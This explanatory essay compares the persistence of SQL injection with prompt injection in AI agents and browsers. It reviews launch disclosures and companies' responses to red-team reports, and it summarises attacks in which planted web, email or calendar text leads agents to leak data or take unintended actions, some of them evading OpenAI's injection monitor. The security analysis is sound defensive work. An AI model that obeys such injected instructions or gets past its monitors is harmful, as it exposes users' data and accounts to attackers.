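MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake, whereas a CVE entry records a single flaw in a particular product. MITRE also ranks the 25 most dangerous types. Cross-site scripting ranked first and SQL injection second in 2010, according to InfoQ's *Top 25 Programming Errors* (2010), and they held the same places in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE had not announced a 2026 edition by 28 October, according to its *News & Events* (2026).

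The rankings of SQL injection and cross-site scripting have changed over time. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) lists both among 15 types of weakness that appeared in every edition of the Top 25 from 2019 to 2023. Cross-site scripting returned to first place in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024).

The ranking method has changed, however. The 2011 edition used surveys and interviews. Beginning with MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019), each type's score combined its frequency in public CVE records with its average severity. In that edition, cross-site scripting had 3,430 records and an average severity of 5.8 out of 10, while SQL injection had 977 records and an average severity of 9.1.

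A type of flaw can also rise in a ranking because others fall. SQL injection rose from sixth place in 2019 to third in MITRE's *2022 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2022), although its score fell from 24.5 to 22.1. MITRE had moved many flaws out of broad categories that used to rank above SQL injection and into more specific ones.

| Edition | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection | Source |
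|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1st | 2nd | InfoQ |
| 2011 | 4th | 1st | MITRE |
| 2019 | 2nd | 6th | MITRE |
| 2021 | 2nd | 6th | MITRE |
| 2022 | 2nd | 3rd | MITRE |
| 2023 | 2nd | 3rd | MITRE |
| 2024 | 1st | 3rd | MITRE |
| 2025 | 1st | 2nd | MITRE |

The underlying counts show that SQL injection was about as common in the 2022 edition as in the 2019 edition. SQL injection records rose from 977 in 2017 and 2018 to 1,263 in 2020 and 2021, but total records also grew, from about 25,000 to 37,899, so SQL injection's share fell from about 3.9% to 3.3%. Its share of the causes that analysts could assign rose from 3.7% to 4.1%.

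MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports a much larger increase, with SQL injection gaining almost 1,000 records and cross-site scripting more than 3,000 in one year. MITRE attributes this partly to growth in the number of records and changes in how it and others classify them, so the increase doesn't show that programmers became more careless. But these figures don't suggest that either flaw is close to disappearing from the software that CVE covers.

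### Why the fix has not been enough

In 2023, attackers exploited a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer application. The attacks affected thousands of organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Secure by Design Alert* (2024). CISA and the FBI responded on 25 March 2024 with an alert asking senior executives at software companies to have their code formally reviewed. They noted that others had called SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw since at least 2007. In May and July, CISA issued similar alerts about two other old types of flaw, in which a user's text can direct a program to the wrong file or run as an operating system command.

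SQL injection persists partly because of old code. A large application may contain thousands of database commands, and an attacker needs only one built by pasting text together. Rewriting these commands takes time and adds nothing customers can see.

New programmers also keep making the mistake, because pasting the surname into the query is the obvious approach and works for names like Smith. The library might run its website for months before someone joins with an apostrophe in their surname, such as O'Reilly, and the query fails.

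Even experts have fallen victim to SQL injection. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced parameterised queries in June 2004, according to CISA and the FBI. In 2011, attackers used SQL injection to break into MySQL.com, which MITRE lists among that year's victims along with the security company HBGary Federal. Somebody at both organisations surely knew about SQL injection, but that did not protect every page of their websites.

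Companies also have weak incentives to remove the flaw because their customers bear most of the cost of an attack, as CISA and the FBI argue in the alert. An editor commented in SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), a newsletter item from a security training organisation, that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design".

CISA and the FBI want companies to make the safe method the default. A company can give its programmers a library that builds every database command with placeholders, and check new code for commands built any other way before adding it to the product. A single programmer's mistake is then less likely to expose millions of people's data.

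### Whether safer defaults worked

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, believes that safer defaults have helped make SQL injection rare in websites. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, he writes that the flaw was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults.

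He gives no figures for this decline, and MITRE put SQL injection in second place the same week. Both could be right, because CVE records typically leave out flaws in online services and in software that a company writes for its own use, as MITRE explained in 2019. Websites could therefore have become much safer while commercial software products kept the flaw.

David C, CISA and the FBI cite no study that measured the rate of SQL injection before and after a framework made the safe method its default, or the rate of cross-site scripting before and after a framework introduced automatic escaping. Safe defaults plausibly reduced both flaws, since they protect programmers who have never heard of either, but the size of any reduction is unclear.

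The gap in the CVE records also makes MITRE's ranking a poor way to compare these flaws with prompt injection. Prompt injection's absence from the 2025 top 25 is weak evidence that it is rare, because most of the AI products in published attacks are online services. In April 2026, MITRE added a view to its catalogue that groups weaknesses related to AI products, which may make them easier to find and count.

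### Why a model has no placeholder

David C wrote his article because he noticed that many security specialists assume prompt injection is much like SQL injection. He considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists and developers only have to apply it.

He argues that a database runs commands and uses data in separate operations, and that a parameterised query ensures the user's text is used only as data. A language model has just one operation, predicting the next token, and neither training nor marking passages as data changes that. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection.

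In one of his examples, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application. The example also shows why a placeholder for models would be hard to build. A database can search for O'Reilly without interpreting the name, but a CV has to influence the model's answer for the score to be useful. The developer wants the score to reflect the applicant's work experience and not the hidden instruction, but both are ordinary sentences in the same document, and no exact rule separates them.

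The argument is convincing for current models. It doesn't rule out large improvements in training or a different kind of model that processes instructions and data separately, and David C writes "may" and "a good chance" instead of "never". But even a result like Claude Opus 5's in the browser tests, where no attack got past the safeguards, covers only a sample of attacks. Developers don't need to measure an attack success rate for a correctly used parameterised query, because the database will treat the value as data however often the attacker tries.

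David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He doubts that developers can ever repair a language model as they can an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote the billing file. He says they should therefore assume an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after limiting those tools, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

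He likes a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the rest of the mailbox. The rule would stop most of the published attacks on mail agents, but it would also stop an agent from looking up an earlier message to answer a customer's question, which people want mail agents to do.

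David C also advises organisations to log failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. These logs could catch someone who practises on the target's own system. They would be little use to the victim of an attack like Zenity's calendar invitation, because the researchers rehearsed it on their own accounts. The company that runs the agent might notice such practice, though.

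### How far the comparison holds

David C still fears that prompt injection will repeat SQL injection's history. Companies had put databases behind many of their websites by about 2010, and few had protected them. Now companies are adding language models to most of their applications. Prompt injection could spread in the same way even if it needs a different fix.

By his dating, SQL injection peaked six years after MySQL introduced a fix that was complete wherever programmers used it. Developers of AI agents face the same deadlines, staff turnover and weak incentives, but they have no equivalent fix.

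Some security failures in AI products have a fix that works whatever the model does. Blocking outside images, for example, stops data from leaking through image requests, yet this leak came back in one Google product after another. SQL injection recurred in much the same way, because the fix protected only the code that contained it and each new team had to apply it again. Better models would have made the Google leaks less frequent, but Google could have prevented them without a better model.

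In other ways, prompt injection may be easier to reduce than the older flaws. A handful of companies supply the models behind most well-known agents. When one of them trains a model to resist injected instructions better, every product that switches to the new model can benefit without changing its own code. With SQL injection, programmers had to correct their database commands one by one. The benefit is only partial, though, and varies between products, as Wang, Li and colleagues found when they tested the same models in two shopping agents.

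SQL injection is one of the easier flaws to identify, according to the comment in the SANS newsletter, because a reviewer can look for commands that contain pasted text. A similar review of AI agents would flag every agent that reads anything from outside. The reviewer would then have to work out what each agent could do with its tools, which may change whenever somebody connects a new tool.

### Separated designs as a replacement for placeholders

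Even if David C's view of models is right, something like a parameterised query may still be possible at the level of the whole agent. In CaMeL, the planning model writes its program before any model has read the email, much as the database determines what a command does before it uses the surname. The email can then supply a value for the program, such as a date, but can't add a step to it. David C recommends CaMeL and the designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues as ways to limit what an attack can do.

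The comparison between parameterised queries and CaMeL extends to their weaknesses. Neither method checks whether data is true, so a parameterised query will store a false surname and CaMeL will search for hotels on a false date. Both also lose their guarantee when outside text is meant to determine what happens. A placeholder can't hold a column name, and CaMeL can't distinguish a legitimate step from a malicious one when the user has asked it to follow a document's instructions. The remedy in both cases is a fixed list of permitted choices.

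The main difference is that preventing SQL injection usually takes little extra work and doesn't limit what the software can do. A parameterised query does the same job as a command with user input pasted into it, so a framework can make it the default without customers noticing. CaMeL uses more text than an unprotected agent and completes fewer tasks, especially tasks that involve operating a computer screen. Customers would notice if a company made such a separated design the default, and the company would have to compete with agents that can do more.

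The incentives that allowed SQL injection to persist would therefore work even more strongly against separated designs. They should matter least for agents with a narrow job, such as sorting invoices, because a fixed plan restricts such agents very little. General-purpose assistants and AI browsers would lose the most functionality, and they also read the most text from strangers.

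## What developers knew at launch and how they handled reports

A programmer who leaves a SQL injection flaw in a website may never have heard of the problem. Developers of AI agents usually describe a product's risks when they release it, so their launch documents can show whether they knew about prompt injection. If they regard it as a known vulnerability class (a family of flaws with one cause, found in many products), they are likely to name it at launch, report tests and include safeguards. If each team discovers the attack for itself, its launch documents are unlikely to mention it, and the first outside report is likely to lead to basic fixes.

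### What companies disclosed at launch

OpenAI knew about prompt injection when it announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. Its testers had also found that plugins without safeguards could get around safety restrictions or misuse the information sent to them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and decide how quickly to widen access. It gave no test figures, so outsiders couldn't judge how well the safeguards worked.

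Anthropic gave a more specific warning when it released computer use in October 2024. It said Claude might see prompt injections because it read screenshots from computers connected to the internet, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new AI model can control your computer*. Rehberger's attack reached Claude that way a few days later. In a passage Willison (2024) quoted, Anthropic said it had trained its new models on such attacks and built its own tests. It advised developers to run computer use in a dedicated virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and websites, and keep a person involved.

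In the same passage, Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user and says the models had become better at recognising hostile prompts "from a user". Both statements describe direct injection, whereas the new danger in computer use was text from web pages and files. Anthropic may have trained the models on both kinds of attack, but the passage doesn't show this.

OpenAI published much more about Operator in January 2025. It tested the model on 31 scenarios in which older versions had followed an injected instruction. The final model still did so in 23% of them, compared with 62% with no protection and 47% with protective instructions alone. After reviewing the failures by hand, OpenAI considered only one truly concerning, and a separate monitoring model caught it.

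The monitor detected all but one of 77 injection attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The company responded quickly, but it had needed the session to reveal what the monitor was missing. Rehberger got past the monitor within weeks of the launch.

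It is harder to establish what Perplexity knew when it released Comet. Chaikin and Sahib found that the browser passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing the page from the user's request. OWASP had advised developers two years earlier to keep them separate. The omission suggests poor preparation, but it does not show that Perplexity was unaware of prompt injection.

Anthropic released Claude for Chrome to only 1,000 subscribers at first and put other users on a waiting list. It did so because of security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*.

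OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes prompt injection without using the term. OpenAI warned that instructions hidden in a web page or email could lead the agent to steal data or take actions the user didn't intend. It said it had spent thousands of hours testing for such attacks, but that its safeguards would not stop all of them. For details, it referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT's agent mode, published in July.

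| Product | Warning about the attack | Tests reported | Safeguards and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | By name | Internal and outside testing, no figures | Waitlist; OpenAI's own browsing plugin could only load pages |
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | By name | Internal test sets | Training; advice to isolate the agent |
| Operator, January 2025 | By name | Rates for the model and the monitor | Confirmations, supervised use of some sites, monitor, limited preview |
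| Comet, 2025 | – | – | Page text not separated from the user's request |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | Security concerns | – | 1,000 subscribers at first |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Described but not named | Thousands of hours of testing, no figures | No downloads or access to local files; logged-out mode; supervised use of some sites |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Advice to watch for suspicious actions | – | Virtual machine with few permitted domains |
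| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | By name | Several injection tests | – |

A dash means the point is not established either way. The last row covers a model, not an agent, but Anthropic's customers build agents on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about prompt injection when they launched their later products, but OpenAI sometimes described it in words that could easily lead customers to think it had just appeared. OpenAI called it an "emerging risk" in the Operator system card, nearly two years after its own testers had found it in plugins, and its security chief used the same words about Atlas.

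Developers haven't steadily disclosed more detail either. OpenAI published how often prompt injection had worked in its tests of Operator, but nine months later, readers of the Atlas announcement had to look for a different product's system card to find such a figure.

### An unsolved problem, according to its developers

The day after the Atlas launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post on X. He expected attackers to spend considerable time and money on it. He also wrote that OpenAI wanted people to trust the agent with their browser as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison (2025) quotes most of the post in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

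Willison was glad that OpenAI admitted this but doubted that its layers of protection were a credible answer, because a determined attacker needs only one way through. He had more confidence in OpenAI's plan to look for attacks across all its users and block them quickly. This would shorten the time a new attack remained useful, but it wouldn't protect the first people attacked.

In December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month. OpenAI's explanation for the public defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving an attacker what the attacker wants.

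A company that compares prompt injection to phishing can promise to make attacks rarer without promising to end them, because people don't expect a mail provider to eliminate phishing. That limited promise is reasonable for a model that reads strangers' text, but it is a poor excuse for the parts of an attack that depend on ordinary code, such as an application that loads any image the model links to.

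Google has described indirect injection as a lasting problem and admitted that Chrome's agent remains exposed to it. When Microsoft repaired Copilot, it treated EchoLeak and SearchLeak as security flaws in the product, not as an unavoidable feature of language models.

Perplexity also treated Zenity's calendar attack on Comet as a serious flaw. It blocked the agent from local files, required users to confirm more of the agent's sensitive actions, and let companies switch the agent off on chosen websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Zenity had found no flaw in the password manager 1Password, but its makers added an option to require explicit confirmation before the extension fills in a password. With that option on, Comet can use an unlocked 1Password less freely.

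Anthropic's position is harder to summarise, because it has published more injection results than its competitors and also left some reported attacks alone.

### How companies responded to reports

Perplexity answered Brave's report on Comet within two days, but its fixes were incomplete and Brave had to report the problem again. Of the products in the table, Comet comes closest to the pattern expected from a team new to the attack, which is to add basic protections after an outsider asks for them.

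Brave had recommended that the browser keep page content separate from the user's request, check each proposed action against that request, ask before sensitive actions, and separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas, but he doesn't say which ones.

Atlas had a separate agent mode and asked before some actions, so the claim that Brave influenced its design is plausible. But OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, already asked for confirmation in January 2025, seven months before Brave published its advice. OpenAI could have taken that part of the design from Operator, so without a statement from the company, the similarity is weak evidence of Brave's influence.

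OpenAI dealt quickly with Rehberger's attack on Operator. He sent the company details and videos about three weeks before he published, so he must have had a working attack within about a week of the launch. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two weeks after his report and then stopped. Embrace the Red says the details of the fix are unknown and that other ways around the monitor very likely exist.

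Rehberger also noticed that catching some of his attempts had not made the monitor better at stopping later ones. When he came back a few days later with improved text, the attack often worked. OpenAI had shown that it could update the monitor within a day of recognising a new attack, but the company evidently didn't recognise this one from the monitor's alarms in those few days.

Zenity's browser study offers the widest comparison of responses because Zenity told all five companies about its findings before its August 2026 talk, as CTech reported. According to SC Media (2026), only Google fixed every flaw reported to it, and it paid the researchers $1,000. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't think them worth fixing or had seen them before. Zenity writes that some companies released fixes quickly while others treated the behaviour as intended.

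Judging by those replies, none of the companies seems to have been surprised by prompt injection. A company that had seen a flaw before had either received an earlier report or found it internally, and the flaw was still there when Zenity tested. "Not worth fixing" is a judgement about priorities. A company's failure to reproduce an attack is harder to interpret. The company may have looked carelessly, but models don't behave the same way on every run, and an update could have changed the result between Zenity's test and the company's.

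SC Media doesn't match each reply to a company or say how many of the flaws were Google's, so its account isn't enough to rank all five companies. Google also responded differently depending on the product. It fixed everything Zenity found in Chrome, but less than a year earlier it had classed the image leak in Antigravity as intended behaviour.

Anthropic classed Zenity's findings on Claude for Chrome as "informative", according to SecurityWeek, even though the attack had led to the takeover of other accounts. It had used the same label for Rehberger's attack on computer use in 2024. But Anthropic took less than two weeks to remove the domain lookups that leaked data from Claude Code.

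The difference may be that fixing Claude Code required only a shorter list of permitted commands, while the other two attacks relied on the model following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic could well regard the second problem as something to address in its next round of training rather than with a patch. That wouldn't explain the Cowork case, though, because Anthropic had known for months that files could be sent to an attacker through a permitted domain, and ordinary code could have blocked that route.

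SecurityWeek wrote in August 2026 that Zenity's findings on Atlas remained unpatched, while Gulf News reported that OpenAI had deployed updates earlier in the year to strengthen the browser's protections. Both reports can be true if the updates made attacks less likely without removing the browser's ability to read one website and act on another, which Zenity had exploited. Neither report includes a retest that would show how much harder the attack had become.

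### Known attacks by unexpected routes

Knowing that prompt injection exists is easier than foreseeing how a particular attack will work. OpenAI had identified hostile websites as a threat to Operator but apparently did not expect a page that transmitted text as the agent typed it. Similarly, the limits on OpenAI's own browsing plugin in 2023 did not stop Rehberger from using another developer's plugin.

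Failures of this kind will probably continue even at careful companies, because a new product gives the agent new tools and nobody can list in advance every way to combine them. Greshake and colleagues predicted worms and attacks through memory in 2023, but developers who took both predictions seriously would still have had to work out where they applied in their own products.

Reusing an existing fix should be much easier, and OpenAI did so in a later version of Operator. That version's system card lists the confirmations, supervision, refusals and monitor "as before". The agent asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test set. Atlas also kept supervised use, called "Watch Mode", in which the agent was supposed to pause on sensitive sites if the user switched to another tab.

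Watch Mode carried over to Atlas, but it did not work when Willison tested it shortly after the launch. It did not appear on GitHub or an online bank, and Atlas kept working while he used another application. He tested only those two sites, and OpenAI may have later changed the list of sites that trigger Watch Mode.

Fixes spread less reliably between teams and companies, as the repeated image leaks at Google and OpenAI showed. In these cases, developers came closest to encountering the flaw for the first time. Someone at the company already knew about the attack, and someone may even have written a fix, but the team building the next product didn't apply it.

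The distinction also helps in judging a developer's claim that it did not foresee an attack. The claim is reasonable when the attack came through a third-party plugin, less so when the route was already public, and hardly at all when the developer had already closed the same route in another product.

### Whether the industry is normalising deviance

Rehberger thinks developers who know about prompt injection still release vulnerable agents because they have gradually become used to the danger. He borrows the term "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to describe how an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own safety rules because nothing terrible has happened yet.

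Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* argues that ordinary software should check a language model's output before anything important depends on it. Instead, it argues, AI companies let agents act on the output unchecked, find that this usually works, and then drop some of the human oversight as well. It compares this to the mistake made before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had data showing that seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters eroded more in the cold, but earlier flights had returned safely, and the organisation came to treat the erosion as acceptable.

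According to the essay, the constant stream of demonstrations shows that developers are "either unaware of this or are simply accepting the deviance". The largest companies' launch documents show that they knew about the risks. According to a summary on daily.dev, the essay itself cites Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledging such risks.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, found the argument persuasive. No prompt injection had yet caused large, well-publicised economic damage, and he connected the argument to his worry that people might not care until one did.

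OpenAI has made a case for its approach in its publications, though not in reply to Rehberger. It has said since 2023 that it releases products in stages to study how people use them and correct problems before more people depend on them. In December 2025, it acknowledged that agent mode widened the scope for attacks and called being "clear-eyed about that tradeoff" part of building responsibly. On this view, the company has weighed a known risk against the product's usefulness, told its customers about the risk, and given them ways to reduce it.

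OpenAI and Anthropic publish warnings about prompt injection, and Anthropic also publishes attack success rates that make its own products look bad. A company that publicly calls a problem unsolved is still aware of it. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, the crew were not told how worried some engineers were about the booster seals.

But public warnings don't show that OpenAI would stop if the risk turned out to be too high. A staged release is a strong safeguard only if bad results can delay the next stage. The Operator system card says OpenAI planned to widen access as it learned and improved, but gives no attack success rate or other result that would delay this. The plugin announcement sets no such condition either. After Rehberger demonstrated email theft, OpenAI changed its rules for plugin makers but left other vulnerable plugins available.

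Disclosing a risk also leaves part of the decision to users, who may not be able to make it. Stuckey advised Atlas users to stay logged in only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and compared this to what people had to learn about computer viruses in the early 2000s. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones became safer by restricting what software could do. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, quoted by Nolan, thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users until agents had much clearer limits.

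The drift Rehberger describes seems to fit Claude Code better than Claude for Chrome. Anthropic appears to have kept the first release of Claude for Chrome small on purpose, accepting fewer customers to lower the risk. In Claude Code, a classifier now gives many of the approvals that programmers once gave themselves. Anthropic commissioned tests of the classifier mode rather than relying only on the lack of a disaster, but the change still removed some human checking from a system that could run programs on a customer's computer.

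The comparison with Challenger understates how hard prompt injection can be to detect. Everyone could see that a shuttle had been lost, but the victim of a prompt injection may never learn that an agent copied their mail. A year without known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI company than a series of safe flights was for NASA. Even the unauthorised release of Cline, two months after Willison's post, did so little apparent harm that a company reassured by near misses could count it as another one.
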